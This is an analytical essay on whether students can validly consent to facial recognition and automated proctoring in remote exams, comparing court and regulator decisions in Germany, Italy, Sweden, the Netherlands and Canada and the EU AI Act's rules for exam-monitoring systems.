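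The amount is not unusual for data protection cases in Germany. In March 2026, a Frankfurt court awarded 200 euros over data scraped from a social network (Albrecht, 2026, *OLG Frankfurt a.M.: 200 EUR Schadensersatz nach Art. 82 DSGVO wegen Kontrollverlust*). In September, a court in Hamm awarded 750 euros for unlawful data collection by Meta's business tools (Albrecht, 2026, *OLG Hamm*).

The student had to pay 80 per cent of the costs and the university 20 per cent, in line with her winning 200 of the 1,000 euros. Her share of the costs of two rounds of litigation was probably more than the 200 euros she won. She had the support of the Gesellschaft für Freiheitsrechte (GFF), a civil rights organisation that had appealed for plaintiffs in *Monitoring of online examinations*, but few students would sue on these terms without such support. The court did not allow a further appeal on points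 of law.

Such awards could still add up for a university. If the Open University of Catalonia had owed 200 euros to each of the 31,501 students it examined with face recognition, it would have paid 6.3 million euros instead of a fine of 20,000. But each student would have had to sue and convince a court that they had personally suffered.

### Whether a better consent form would have worked

A good consent form could easily have supplied what the court found missing. It might include the information required by Bavaria's rules on remote exams, in Bayerisches Staatsministerium für Wissenschaft und Kunst's *BayFEV mit Begründung*. Before students consent to automated video supervision, the university must tell them how it works and how they could take the exam in person. Universities may use automated supervision only if they don't have enough staff to supervise by video, and they must document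 the shortage.

If Erfurt had given its student such a form in 2020, and she had ticked a box beside a clear statement about face recognition, her consent would have been explicit and probably informed. The court would then have had to decide whether it was freely given, and the form would have been evidence. On an accurate form, the only choices for a student with a working webcam would have been to agree or to wait for an ordinary exam at some unknown date. Under the European Data Protection Board's guidelines, that choice is a weak basis for free consent.

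The university might still have won if it could prove that any student who asked could sit the exam on campus. The court wrote that the public interest did not justify biometric processing *without* explicit consent, which suggests that the judges thought valid consent was possible, but this is weak evidence of how they would have ruled. A better consent form would certainly have changed the court's reasoning, but probably not the result, unless the university had also opened its campus exams to students who objected.

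Rachut and Besner (2021), of Bavaria's competence centre for remote exams, write that the state made its rules partly because exams based only on students' consent were legally uncertain. Another German state's law, reproduced in Hochschule Schmalkalden's *Rechtsgrundlagen Bundesweite Übersicht*, makes remote exams outside university premises and test centres voluntary. It suggests that universities ensure this by offering an on-site exam on the same date.

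### Erfurt's later rules

The exam rules of Universität Erfurt (2023) made remote exams voluntary and allowed them only if every student could instead take an electronic exam on campus at the same time, under human supervision. By 2024 the university also required written consent for remote exams.

The rules dealt quite well with delay. If too many students wanted the campus exam, the university had to move the exam to the resit date and set a new resit date, preferably in the same semester. This seems to have applied to everyone, including those who had chosen to stay at home. Objectors might therefore have had to wait, but their classmates would have waited too, so the delay would not have penalised students for refusing the software.

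Students had to choose between a remote and an on-campus exam at least 28 days beforehand, and they could not change that choice for the exam or the resit. The GDPR lets people withdraw consent at any time, but a student who withdrew it a week before the exam had already given up the right to a place on campus. A university needs some notice to book rooms, but keeping a few spare seats would have solved most of this problem.

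With those rules and a clear form, Erfurt would have had a much stronger case than it had in 2020. But its senate voted to abolish automated remote exams on 2 July 2025. The lawsuit may have influenced that vote, but the judgment can't have caused it, because it came more than four months later. The new rules of Universität Erfurt (2025) took effect on 1 April 2026.

The university then planned to hold supervised exams on campus, on computers or on paper, from winter 2025. Universität Erfurt's *Handreichung zur Planung von e-Präsenzklausuren ab WS 2025-26* (2025), a guide for teaching staff, tells invigilators to check student cards at each desk. It also says that students who cannot *or do not want to* use their own computers can use the university's. In 2020, students could get a university computer only by declaring that they lacked the equipment.

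## Bocconi University and whether unequal power alone defeats consent

In September 2021, Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, fined Bocconi University, a private university in Milan, 200,000 euros. It found that students could not freely consent to face recognition by the university that grades them, and one of its reasons was the university's power over them. The Erfurt court, which ruled later, did not have to decide this question. If a university's power over its students is enough to make their consent invalid, offering another exam can't solve the problem, however good the alternative is.

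### What Bocconi told its students

Bocconi used Respondus' LockDown Browser and Respondus Monitor for remote exams during the pandemic, and a student complained. According to *Bocconi University*, an entry in Enforcement Tracker's database of GDPR fines, the software photographed each student at the start, recorded the exam with sound and then assigned a "review priority" to guide the examiner.

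Bocconi did not tell students in advance that it would record them and process the images, or how long it would keep their data. It mentioned in general terms that data might leave the EU, but did not properly explain that the data would go to the United States. Students had to gather even this information from several documents. Any consent they gave was therefore poorly informed, which is a defect even if nobody pressured them.

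The Garante also objected that Bocconi kept the data for 12 months, longer than it needed to check the exams. Bocconi's contract with Respondus relied on the Privacy Shield, a US-EU data transfer agreement that the EU's Court of Justice had declared invalid.

Bocconi denied that it processed biometric data. According to *No biometric surveillance for Italian students during exams* (2021), by the digital rights network EDRi, the university argued that identification took place only when a professor looked at the picture from the start of the exam. This contradicted both its own privacy policy and Respondus's declaration that its software created a biometric template to check that the same person stayed in front of the screen. EDRi adds that the Garante treated the behaviour flags as profiling and thought that this kind of supervision could affect students emotionally, making the flags less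 accurate. For example, a student might fidget out of worry that the software flags fidgeting.

The dispute reached Italy's highest civil court, the Court of Cassation. The University of Padova Human Rights Centre's *The protection of personal data*, a review of Italian case law, identifies the court's decision no. 12967 of 13 May 2024 as the Bocconi case. According to the official summary, Corte di Cassazione's *Riservatezza* (2024), proctoring software of this type processes biometric data if it analyses a person's physical or behavioural traits, highlights anomalies and produces a video or photo that allows or confirms the person's identification. This holds even if a human makes the final check, so Bocconi's argument about the professor fails. The summary doesn't mention consent.

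### The reported cut to 150,000 euros

In August 2026, Constructor Tech's *How to Run Exam Monitoring in Italy Without Getting Fined* reported that court proceedings had reduced Bocconi's fine to 150,000 euros. Constructor Tech sells proctoring software and cites no judgment for the figure.

The official sources on the case don't confirm a lower fine. The Court of Cassation's summary gives no amount. The Garante wrote in January 2026 that the Court of Cassation had upheld its Bocconi decision and that a court in Milan then did the same on 19 November 2025, but it didn't mention a lower fine. Enforcement Tracker still lists 200,000 euros.

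It is still quite possible that the fine was reduced. The Milan court ruled eighteen months after the Court of Cassation, perhaps because the higher court had sent the case back, and a court can lower a fine while upholding the finding against a university. But the figure of 150,000 euros remains unconfirmed until someone finds a judgment that states it.

### Why consent failed at Bocconi

EDRi's account of the decision contains two separate reasons. Bocconi processed the data to award degrees with legal value, and there was a specific imbalance between the university and its students. The Garante concluded that consent was not the legal basis for the processing and was not freely given.

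The "legal value" of a degree means that the Italian state recognises it, for example when someone applies for a public sector job that requires one. A university that examines students for such a degree performs a public task, even if the university is private. In the Garante's view, the law has to authorise what a university does with personal data for that task, and students' consent can't replace that authorisation. The Garante's March 2020 guidance had already told universities that they needed no specific consent from students or lecturers for distance teaching, because teaching was part of their official function. By the same reasoning, a signed consent form couldn't make Bocconi's use of students' data in proctored exams lawful.

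This first reason doesn't depend on pressure. Even a student who preferred the software to any human invigilator couldn't have given Bocconi a legal basis by consenting.

The power imbalance puts pressure on students, but it is hard to tell how much weight it would have carried alone. According to Enforcement Tracker, students could take the online exam only if they consented. Bocconi offered an in-person alternative, but attending during the pandemic meant a higher risk of infection. Students also worried that refusing the online exam would hurt their grades. If unequal power were enough to defeat consent, even a perfectly safe exam hall would have made no difference, and the Garante could have ignored the infection risk. It included that risk in its reasoning, which suggests that the alternatives mattered, although authorities often add arguments they don't strictly need.

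If Bocconi had let objectors sit the same online exam at the same time, with a human invigilator watching by live video, nobody would have risked infection. Students might still have feared that objecting would hurt their grades, but Bocconi could have removed much of that fear by not telling markers who had objected. Consent to the face template would then have looked fairly free, provided that Bocconi had also explained the software properly.

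Offering Bocconi's students another exam wouldn't have satisfied the Garante, Italy's data protection authority, because the degree would have had the same legal value and no statute allowed universities to use biometric data in exams. The same offer would probably have been enough in Catalonia, where the data protection authority ordered the Open University of Catalonia to collect explicit consent from students who could choose another exam.

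### eCampus and the courses run by its competitors

Teacher trainees at eCampus, an Italian online university with almost 50,000 students, had to accept facial recognition to attend their lessons. The authority Garante Privacy fined the university 50,000 euros for this in its *Provvedimento del 29 gennaio 2026* (2026). The software checked attendance, not exams, but trainees had to attend to qualify.

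At first, eCampus had participants click a pop-up window to confirm they were there. It decided that a click wasn't good enough proof for lessons with 400 to 500 participants, and in April 2024 it switched to facial recognition. Participants registered with a photograph of their face and one of their identity document. The lecturer could start a check at any point in a lesson, and participants then took a new picture by webcam for the software to compare with the first.

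eCampus relied on explicit consent. Its privacy notice warned that anyone who didn't consent couldn't take part in the lessons. The university nevertheless considered this consent free, because people who refused could take one of the many in-person courses that other institutions ran.

The Garante answered with the European Data Protection Board's rule that a competitor's service doesn't make consent freely given. Otherwise, the Board explains, a person's freedom would depend on what other companies offered and whether the person found those offers truly equivalent. The Garante could have relied on this rule alone.

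It added that eCampus was pursuing a public interest and that there was an evident imbalance between the university and the trainees, which made free consent "unlikely". It also held that consent could not be the legal basis in any case, because the course led to a qualification recognised by law. eCampus had cited guidelines from Italy's university evaluation agency, but these only required universities to verify attendance and didn't mention biometrics. The university accepted that it had been performing a public task, and promised to use a different legal basis if it ever introduced a similar system.

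An alternative within eCampus would have been easy to organise. Students whom the software repeatedly failed to recognise could already ask for a check by a member of staff. eCampus could have extended this to students who objected, and a handful of objectors in a class of 500 would have added little work. The university also went back to the pop-up window during the investigation, so it could evidently run the course without measuring faces.

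But a manual check would have removed only the complaint that refusal meant exclusion. eCampus would still have needed a statute.

That part of the Garante's reasoning is open to question. Article 9 of the GDPR lists explicit consent and substantial public interest as separate exceptions to the ban on biometric identification, and nothing in the list makes one displace the other. The Garante itself describes Italian law as allowing biometric processing under one of the conditions in Article 9, which include explicit consent, as long as the processing follows the authority's safeguards.

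The best defence of the Garante is probably that if parliament hasn't let institutions measure faces before awarding an official qualification, they shouldn't be able to acquire that public power by asking the people who need the qualification. This seems too weak a reason to call anyone's consent unfree, but it is a respectable reason to say that the institution needs parliament's permission rather than the student's consent.

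### Staff who preferred the fingerprint reader

Neither Italian university gave people a good way to refuse, so neither case shows what would have happened if it had. A high school in Tropea, in southern Italy, offered its administrative staff an alternative to fingerprinting, which it used to record when they were at work and to prevent damage and vandalism. According to *Biometrics for attendance recording. The Italian SA fines a high school*, a summary on the European Data Protection Board's website, the school took fingerprints only from staff who had consented and did not want to use the traditional method. Constructor Tech reports that the alternative was a badge.

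In March 2025 the Garante fined the school 4,000 euros, even though these employees had apparently got what they wanted. It held that consent is not a valid legal basis in either public or private employment, because employers and employees are in unequal positions.

This goes further than the Board's own guidelines, which accept that employees can sometimes consent freely if refusing has no adverse consequences. The Garante did not ask whether anyone who preferred the badge had suffered for it. Perhaps some had reason to worry, since a person who declines fingerprinting that an employer introduced partly to stop vandalism may wonder whether colleagues will suspect them.

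Like Bocconi, though, the school had no statute to rely on. Italy had repealed its rules on public-sector biometric attendance checks in 2020. Garante Privacy's *Lavoro* (2025), a newsletter item about the case, explains that employees' consent can't make up for a missing legal basis. It also cites the authority's 2019 opinion that general, systematic use of such checks across the public sector is disproportionate. The school would therefore probably have lost even if the Garante had believed that every employee chose freely.

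### Twenty-two pupils in Skellefteå

Sweden's data protection authority had reached a similar result in August 2019. An upper secondary school in Skellefteå had tested facial recognition for about three weeks to record the attendance of 22 pupils. The school board relied on consent and said that pupils could opt out. The authority held the consent invalid because of the clear imbalance between the school and its pupils, who depended on it for their grades and education. It fined the board 200,000 kronor, roughly 20,000 euros.

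This case is the strongest support for the idea that unequal power can defeat consent even when refusing carries no penalty. The trial was small and short, and a pupil who opted out could presumably answer to their name at roll call, as before. But the authority considered the pupil's relationship with the school as well as the choice available.

The school trial still differs considerably from a university exam. Many upper secondary pupils are minors, and a sixteen-year-old may find it harder than a master's student to refuse a teacher's request. The authority also thought the school could record attendance in less intrusive ways, so the trial would have been unlawful even with valid consent.

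### A bar or a presumption

The European Data Protection Board's example of a student magazine, by contrast, suggests that unequal power alone does not defeat consent. The Board accepts students' consent to having their photographs printed if they can refuse without detriment, although their school has as much power over them as the school in Skellefteå had over its pupils.

So there are two positions:

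- **Imbalance as a bar:** if a university has power over a student's grades and degree, the student's consent is invalid, even if refusing would cost nothing.
- **Imbalance as a presumption:** the same power is a reason to assume that consent isn't free, but the university can rebut this by proving that students can refuse without detriment.

The two positions give different answers only when power is unequal and students can refuse without any real disadvantage. Refusing did disadvantage students at Bocconi and eCampus, so those two decisions fit either position.

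| Case | What happened to people who refused | Position it supports |
|---|---|---|
| Bocconi | In-person exam with a risk of infection | Either |
| eCampus | Exclusion from the course | Either |
| Tropea | They used the traditional method | Bar, for employees |
| Skellefteå | They could opt out, according to the school board | Bar, for school pupils |
| Open University of Catalonia, after the order | Another exam, which the student chooses | Presumption |
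| Student magazine | The school leaves out their photograph | Presumption |

The text of the GDPR fits the presumption better. Under Recital 43, free consent is "unlikely" where there is a clear imbalance, but still possible. When the Garante also used "unlikely" about eCampus, it cited the passage in the Board's guidelines warning public authorities that other legal bases are usually more appropriate. It did not discuss the next passage, where the Board says that public authorities can sometimes rely on consent and gives the magazine as an example. The Spanish authority also found that VIU's students had no real and effective alternative, which it would not have needed to find if no alternative could have made their consent free.

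A supporter of the bar can reply that appearing in a magazine is a poor comparison for exams. A student who refuses software meant to catch cheats may well worry that the examiner will suspect them of cheating, particularly if only three people in a class of two hundred refuse, whereas staying out of a magazine raises no suspicion. The university can promise not to hold a refusal against them, but the student can't check that it keeps this promise, and Bocconi's students had this fear about their grades. In exams and attendance checks, the institution also asks for consent in order to exercise the same power that makes refusal hard, whereas it prints a magazine for other reasons.

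This is a good argument for making the presumption hard to rebut, but it doesn't quite establish an absolute bar, because a university can reduce the fear. eCampus sent the results of its face checks to the university's administration rather than the lecturer, and a university could handle refusals the same way. If an administrative office arranges the other exam and the examiner marks all the papers without seeing names, the examiner won't know who refused and so can't punish them for it. It would help even more if many students chose the human invigilator for ordinary reasons, such as a bad internet connection, because objectors wouldn't stand out.

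The bar has a practical advantage, because an authority can't interview thousands of students to find out who felt free. But it also overrides people like the staff in Tropea, who seem to have preferred the fingerprint reader. And it would stop protecting students if the Italian parliament authorised facial recognition in exams, with suitable safeguards, because universities could then use it without asking for consent and students who objected couldn't refuse. Under the presumption, a university that relies on consent has to keep a real alternative open.

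For adult students, the decisions support a strong presumption that unequal power invalidates consent, more than an absolute bar. The two decisions closest to a bar concern employees and school pupils, and in both the authority had another reason to find the processing unlawful. In Italy the difference hardly matters at present because, under the Garante's argument about public tasks, consent cannot be the legal basis for face recognition in university exams, even if students give it freely.

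### What Italian universities may do without consent

The Garante has since published answers to common questions about remote exams. Mulassano, in *Testing and distance learning*, reports that universities may use proctoring systems but may not process biometric data without a specific legal basis. The authority prefers tools that only stop students from opening other windows and keep no record of what they do.

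Universities may film a student's face if they don't extract biometric data from it, according to Il Sole 24 Ore's *Examination tests and distance learning courses, online Faq of the Privacy Guarantor*. They may not use software that analyses body movements, mouse clicks or typing to produce a risk score. The Garante's ban is much stricter than the Spanish authority's approach to UNIR, whose software searched images from two cameras for forbidden objects. However, the ban is aimed at predictions about behaviour and may not cover every alert about an object.

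Bocconi still uses a Respondus product. Bocconi University's exam privacy notice (2025) lists logs from the Respondus system and data from the university's Wi-Fi network: the device a student used, when and for how long it was connected, which web domains it requested, and the classroom or floor it connected from. The location data suggest that students sit at least some of these exams in Bocconi's buildings. If the university treats this monitoring as part of its public task, as the Garante's reasoning implies it should, a student who dislikes the monitoring cannot stop it by refusing consent.

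## Amsterdam, McMaster and monitoring that does not rest on consent

A university can monitor exams without students' consent as part of its public task if a law gives it the task of examining them and the monitoring is necessary and proportionate. It must still tell students what it does with their data, and it needs a separate legal exception to use face templates. Students can argue that the monitoring is excessive, but refusing consent doesn't by itself stop it.

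Students at the University of Amsterdam (UvA) went to court in 2020 over exam monitoring that did not rest on consent, and lost. In 2021, a student at McMaster University in Canada complained under an Ontario law that also lets universities collect personal data without consent. That complaint was more successful, although the privacy commissioner agreed with the university that it did not need students' consent.

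### The student council's case against Proctorio

In May 2020, two months after the Dutch government closed university buildings, the University of Amsterdam (UvA) decided to use Proctorio, a browser extension from an American company, for exams that had no suitable alternative. The decision applied only during the Covid-19 crisis. Proctorio recorded students' screens, webcams, microphones and keystrokes. It flagged behaviour such as often looking away, or typing much more or less than other students, and a person then checked the recording.

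The University of Amsterdam's (UvA) central student council, a faculty council and one student sued the university over its use of Proctorio. According to *Univ. Amsterdam students file lawsuit over test-taking software, privacy concerns* (NL Times, 2020), UvA had scheduled over 200 proctored exams before the summer, and the central student council wanted students to be able to refuse Proctorio without delaying their studies. The council's chair, Pjotr van der Jagt, asked who decides that there is really no other way to hold an exam.

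The student councils argued that UvA needed their collective agreement, because Dutch councils have a say over changes to exam rules, and that the monitoring broke privacy law. The district court rejected both claims on 11 June 2020. Cursor's *Court sides with University of Amsterdam on use of surveillance software* reports that the exam regulations gave the councils no right of consent over invigilation. The court of appeal later agreed, partly because it considered an online exam equivalent to an ordinary written one, where supervision is normal.

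UvA had at first relied on legitimate interest, a legal basis that public authorities can't use for their official tasks. It added public task as a basis only at the hearing, and the court accepted this. Eskens (2020) points out in *De wettelijke mogelijkheden voor online proctoring door universiteiten zijn zeer beperkt* that UvA's website still gave students the old basis more than six weeks after the ruling. Students who can't refuse the monitoring depend heavily on such information if they want to challenge it.

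The court also had to find a law behind the public task, and it was generous to UvA on this point. Giannopoulou and colleagues report that the judge thought it enough for the law to make the main features known. Dutch law requires universities to hold exams, and the economics faculty's rules allowed digital exams and required invigilation. Eskens objects that the faculty wrote those rules for exams on UvA's premises, so students could not have foreseen that software would watch their bedrooms. Lodder and Westerdijk (2020), in *Nieuwe manier van tentamensurveillance*, defend online proctoring but concede that the rules did not cover online invigilation and that specific rules would have made sense.

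### Whether UvA needed the software

The students appealed, and Eskens (2021) reproduces most of the judgment in *Annotatie bij Hof Amsterdam 1 juni 2021*. The students now wanted the court to ban Proctorio unless the councils or the individual users consented, and to rule out face recognition, eye tracking and room scans even with consent. Both sides accepted that UvA was performing a public task, so they argued mainly about whether it needed Proctorio to do so.

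UvA said that students would fall behind without online exams, since everyone had to stay at home. It argued that essays, open-book exams and oral exams couldn't replace exams that tested whether students had memorised the material, and that without supervision students could cheat on a large scale, for example by sharing answers in WhatsApp groups. The court found these arguments sufficient.

Eskens thinks UvA undermined its own case by stressing memorisation, which should be central to a few first-year courses at most. If so, the argument justifies Proctorio only in those courses. But the students had not named any exam for which UvA used Proctorio despite having an alternative.

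They had instead suggested alternatives in general terms: an honour code, strict time limits, varied questions, open questions with a plagiarism check, and live supervision of all students over software such as Zoom. The court replied that they hadn't shown that every type of exam had a workable and sufficiently fraud-proof alternative.

This is a very demanding test, partly because the students asked for a general ban. A student who challenged one exam would need only one alternative that worked for it. Still, the GDPR requires the university to be able to show that it complies, and UvA knew far better than its students which exams its lecturers could redesign. Giannopoulou and colleagues attribute the outcome more to the students' lack of evidence than to the merits of the software. The court didn't explain what was wrong with live supervision in particular, which would have kept a human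 invigilator.

The Dutch education minister told the lower house of parliament, the Tweede Kamer (2020), that Maastricht University, Utrecht University and the Open University were not using the software for online exams. This doesn't prove that UvA could have done without it, because those universities may have taught different courses or accepted more cheating, but it was a good reason to ask UvA for more detail.

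A Danish university gave its data protection authority a much more specific justification. According to Giannopoulou and colleagues, the university recorded students in only one exam. That exam had a single correct answer and did not ask students to explain how they had reached it, so it was crucial that nobody helped them. The university chose the least intrusive program and kept the data for 21 days. *Rapport definitieve bevindingen*, a Dutch report on distance teaching, similarly recommends that institutions look for less intrusive types of exam first and record why a particular exam needs proctoring.

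### What the appeal court said about faces and rooms

The students suspected that Proctorio recognised faces and tracked eye movements. UvA said the software only looked for unusual behaviour that might indicate cheating. The court held that the possibility of using the recordings for face recognition did not matter without concrete signs that it was happening. This explains much of the difference from the Catalan and Erfurt cases, in which nobody doubted that the software compared faces.

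The students also argued that consent was required because the recordings and student cards could reveal a person's race or religion, which Article 9 protects along with biometric data. The court answered that this protection doesn't cover images unless the university is trying to learn such things from them. Erasmus University Rotterdam (2020) had given its own students a similar explanation. Eskens agrees with the court and adds that the students wrongly cited the definition of ordinary consent, when Article 9 requires explicit consent.

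The court might find this harder today. Giannopoulou and colleagues cite a later ruling in which the EU's Court of Justice held that publishing the name of someone's spouse can count as processing sensitive data, because it indirectly reveals sexual orientation. They argue that proctoring videos should also count, whatever the university intends. That would protect students better but, awkwardly, a university would also need an Article 9 exception to record a live video exam with a human invigilator.

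UvA originally required students to film the whole room, but said it now required only a desk scan. The students produced a screenshot from a September 2020 exam that still included an instruction to scan the room. The court treated this as an isolated incident, although it admitted UvA's communication had not always been clear. It also saw no need for UvA to reveal exactly how the software detects suspicious behaviour, because doing so could help people cheat.

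UvA did not deny that Proctorio interfered with students' right to private life under the European Convention on Human Rights. The court considered the interference lawful and proportionate, mostly for the reasons it had already given. Eskens finds the court's analysis of this point too brief but doubts that a fuller one would have changed the result.

Both rulings came in summary proceedings during the pandemic. The appeal court said the debate would be entirely different if online exams were no longer necessary, so a university with open exam halls can't simply cite the Amsterdam case.

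### When an alternative becomes available

UvA told students that privacy concerns were not enough to earn an exemption. Students could presumably wait for a later exam, and the minister said they were free not to take part in this form of examination. ATP's *Court Decision on Remote Proctoring in the Netherlands*, an account by an association of testing companies, notes that the district court saw no problem with a possible delay for students who objected. Because UvA relied on public task as its legal basis, the delay was just a consequence of missing the exam. If it had relied on consent, the delay would have been a detriment and could have made the consent invalid.

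Eskens concludes from this that if a university says proctoring is necessary, it implies that it has no alternative to offer, so it could never obtain valid consent. By the same reasoning, once it has an alternative, proctoring is no longer necessary, and the university must ask each student for consent.

The first half of this seems right, at least if the university means that no student could sit the exam any other way. The second half is too strict, because a university may have room in a hall for thirty objectors but not for three thousand students, so the software can still be necessary for most of them. The Spanish authority accepted public task as UNIR's legal basis even though UNIR also held in-person exams. The minister later told the Tweede Kamer that Erasmus University was willing to offer an on-site exam to students who objected to proctoring. Erasmus could do so without making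 everyone else's exam depend on consent.

### Why McMaster did not need consent

The Information and Privacy Commissioner of Ontario's *Privacy Complaint PI21-00001* (2024) is about McMaster's use of Respondus Monitor and LockDown Browser. The student who complained in January 2021 didn't want the university to know their name, so the commissioner, Patricia Kosseim, investigated on the office's own initiative.

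Ontario law allows public institutions to collect personal information in three situations: when a statute expressly authorises it, when it is for law enforcement, or when it is "necessary to the proper administration of a lawfully authorized activity". Consent is irrelevant to all three. The McMaster University Act gives the university the power to hold exams and appoint examiners. Kosseim found that this didn't expressly authorise the collection of any particular data. But the power to hold exams includes the power to supervise them, and no rule requires supervision to take place in an exam room.

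The university still had to show that it needed the information. Ontario's Court of Appeal had set a strict test in 2007, requiring each item of information to be necessary and not merely helpful. If an institution can achieve its purpose another way, it must do so.

LockDown Browser passed Commissioner Kosseim's review easily because it collects little more than a student's name and course. Respondus Monitor records video and sound and analyses students' facial expressions, posture, gaze direction and speech. Kosseim calls all of these biometric data, using a broader definition than the GDPR's. She found them necessary because Monitor couldn't work without them.

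This is the weakest part of the report. Almost any software needs the data it collects. A program that judged honesty by heart rate would need students' heart rates, but that wouldn't make heart rates necessary for an exam. The Court of Appeal's test is whether the institution could achieve its purpose another way, and McMaster was already doing that for some students. Human invigilators supervised 34 students over Zoom in 2020–21 and 32 the following year, because these students had registered for disability-related or similar arrangements. McMaster might not have been able to do this for everyone, but the commissioner did not examine whether it could.

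McMaster's criteria for using the software were loose. Even without a pandemic, a course qualified if it was accredited or mandatory, or if its size or type of assessment called for the software. In response to a draft of the report, the university claimed full discretion to use online proctoring for efficiency and commercial viability, "irrespective of necessity". Kosseim was troubled by this and replied that the necessity requirement still applied, but the reply was weaker because the software had just met that requirement so easily.

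### What the commissioner found wrong

McMaster had spread its explanation of the software over several web pages. The commissioner found that this was not proper notice and recommended one clear statement, or at least clear links between the documents.

The more serious problem was that Respondus used samples of the recordings to improve its product. McMaster described these samples as anonymised, but Kosseim held that a video of a student is personal information even without a name. This use required students' consent because they would not expect their university to let a company use their exam recordings for its own commercial purposes, and nobody had asked them. Respondus had stated publicly that it did not use data from the EU or California in this way, so it could evidently run the service without it.

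Consent makes much more sense for Respondus's later study of exam videos than for supervision, because the exam doesn't depend on the study and students can refuse it without losing anything. If a university bundles both uses into one "I agree" button, students lose the one choice they could have made freely, because they can't refuse the study without also refusing supervision.

The contract also gave the recordings too little protection. Kosseim recommended that McMaster obtain written promises from Respondus and stop using Monitor if the company didn't give them promptly. She also recommended that Respondus delete the data at least once a year. Because Ontario had no binding rules on AI in the public sector, she suggested further safeguards, including an assessment of the algorithm's effects, consultation with students and an informal way to challenge flags.

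### The recommended opt-out

Kosseim also recommended that all students be able to choose an in-person exam instead of online proctoring, depending on their circumstances and how comfortable they were with "this relatively invasive technology". This went well beyond McMaster's existing arrangements, since serious discomfort with the software would be enough without a diagnosis.

The commissioner had found that McMaster could lawfully collect the data without consent, so the opt-out was a recommended safeguard and not a condition of lawfulness. It resembles what the Catalan authority ordered the Open University of Catalonia to provide, although the two authorities started from opposite positions on consent. The main difference is that a McMaster student could not have insisted on the in-person exam if the university had ignored the advice.

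It's unclear whether McMaster ever introduced the opt-out. According to its *Respondus* page, the university stopped using Monitor on 1 May 2025, fourteen months after the report, and kept LockDown Browser. The page doesn't include a reason. The report may have contributed to the decision, but so may the price or the return to exam halls.

The University of Ottawa, another Canadian institution, had already tried an opt-out. Its engineering faculty's pandemic exam guidelines let professors use Respondus, although the faculty's executive did not support remote monitoring. Professors who used Respondus had to offer "a fair and effective alternative assessment" to students who opted out for any reason, and had to announce this in the syllabus. So a faculty with technical exams thought an unconditional opt-out was feasible even while its buildings were closed.

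Researchers at the same university reached a stricter conclusion about consent than the Ontario commissioner did. Law professor Céline Castets-Renard led the project, which the Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada summarises in *Online exam proctoring software during the pandemic* (2022). According to Biometric Update's *Online proctoring biometrics use fails to meet Canadian legal threshold, report says*, the project found that proctoring tools don't do enough to ensure free, clear and individual consent from students whose biometric data they collect. That may well be true, but it would not have helped the McMaster student, since Ontario's law didn't require consent for supervision. The finding matters more for companies' use of the data for their own purposes.

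### Supervision as a condition of the exam

Many defenders of proctoring would say that it should never have rested on consent. Universities don't ask students in an exam hall to consent to an invigilator walking past their desks. They would argue that supervision is part of what makes the result an exam grade, so a student who refuses it, like one who refuses to hand in the paper, has not taken the exam. Amsterdam Law School (2020) told its students that universities have a responsibility to guarantee reliable exams, including remote ones. McMaster's *Frequently asked questions* say that Respondus promotes integrity "the same way an invigilator or instructor would during an in-person exam".

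On this view, asking for consent is slightly dishonest, because a request suggests that students may refuse and the university does not intend to let them. It would be more honest to tell students that the university will supervise the exam, and how, and to defend the decision if they object. McMaster did something like this with a standard paragraph for course outlines, which told students that some courses might use proctoring software and what the software might require.

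The exam hall argument is right about supervision in general, because honest students would be worse off if any student could refuse all supervision and still get a grade. Not relying on consent also spares students a meaningless click that the university could later use against them. But the argument proves only that students must accept some form of supervision, which doesn't address the complaint of most objectors, who would accept a human invigilator.

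The comparison with an exam hall is also weaker than it looks. Kosseim notes that a human invigilator watches many students in a neutral place and generally doesn't record them, whereas Monitor watches each student constantly, often at home. Eskens criticises the Amsterdam appeal court for equating the two too easily. Even Lodder and Westerdijk admit that the comparison isn't so simple, because online proctoring stores data and ordinary invigilation doesn't. A face template has no real equivalent in a hall. Room scans also differ, and in the United States they may be subject to constitutional limits on searches.

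Software also makes different mistakes. The commissioner cites research suggesting that proctoring software flags people with darker skin more often, and warns that some disabled students may be flagged for involuntary movements. A student at VU Amsterdam filed a discrimination complaint about Proctorio. According to VU Amsterdam's *Ruling Netherlands Institute for Human Rights* (2023), the institute found no discrimination in that individual case but held that the university had handled the complaint carelessly.

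For a student who can choose between a home exam and a hall, losing some privacy is often a fair exchange for advantages such as no travel and a familiar desk. It's harder to call it an exchange when the university has closed the hall or never had one.

### Objecting is weaker than refusing

If students can't refuse monitoring, they have to rely on the rules about necessity and proportionality. These rules can protect students well. The Italian and Portuguese authorities ruled against universities that had not properly assessed whether their monitoring was necessary and proportionate. Unlike consent, the rules also protect students who click "I agree" without reading. But they work only if courts and regulators enforce them strictly, and the Amsterdam courts and the Ontario commissioner were fairly lenient.

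Under Article 21 of the GDPR, a student can also object to processing that rests on public task. The university must then stop, unless it can show compelling grounds that override the student's interests. It is useful that the university has to prove this, but the right is still much weaker than a right to refuse:

| | Refusing consent under the GDPR | Objecting under Article 21 | The opt-out recommended to McMaster |
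|---|---|---|---|
| Does the student need a reason? | No | Yes, from their own situation | Circumstances or discomfort |
| Can the university override it? | No | Yes, on compelling grounds | Yes, as the advice isn't binding |
| Does the student get another exam? | Yes, if consent is to be free | Not necessarily | Yes, in person |

A student whose only objection is that universities shouldn't film people at home may struggle to show that it relates to their own situation. The university also normally has a month to reply, and the exam may take place before then. A student who wins may not gain much, because the university has to stop processing their data but Article 21 doesn't oblige it to organise a different exam.

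A university could fix most of this voluntarily by setting an early deadline for objections and promising an exam with a human invigilator to any student who objects in time. It would then not have to judge whether each student's reasons are good enough.

### What the EU's AI Act adds

The GDPR's strictest rules depend on whether software builds a face template, while the EU's AI Act of 2024 regulates software according to its purpose. The Act classes AI systems for monitoring students and detecting prohibited behaviour during exams as high-risk, as ANECA, the Spanish accreditation agency, reminded university rectors in an October 2025 circular. This category includes software that flags behaviour without identifying anyone, so it would cover a system like UvA's.

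High-risk systems are legal, but the company that makes the software must manage its risks, test its accuracy and document how it works. A university that uses it must assign competent people to oversee it and tell students that it is being used. Under Article 27, public bodies and private providers of public services must also assess the effect on fundamental rights before they start using the system. They must describe who will be affected, what could go wrong, how people will supervise the system and how those affected can complain. Students can ask for an explanation of a significant adverse decision based on the system's output.

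These duties will not apply to uses such as exam monitoring until 2 December 2027. They were due in August 2026, but an amendment known as the Digital Omnibus, in force since 27 July 2026, postponed them, as the National Law Review reported that month. ANECA had already required proof, for degrees that use tools based on biometric information, that the university had registered its assessment with Spain's AI supervisory agency. If ANECA has kept this requirement, Spanish universities may need the assessment for accreditation before the Act requires it.

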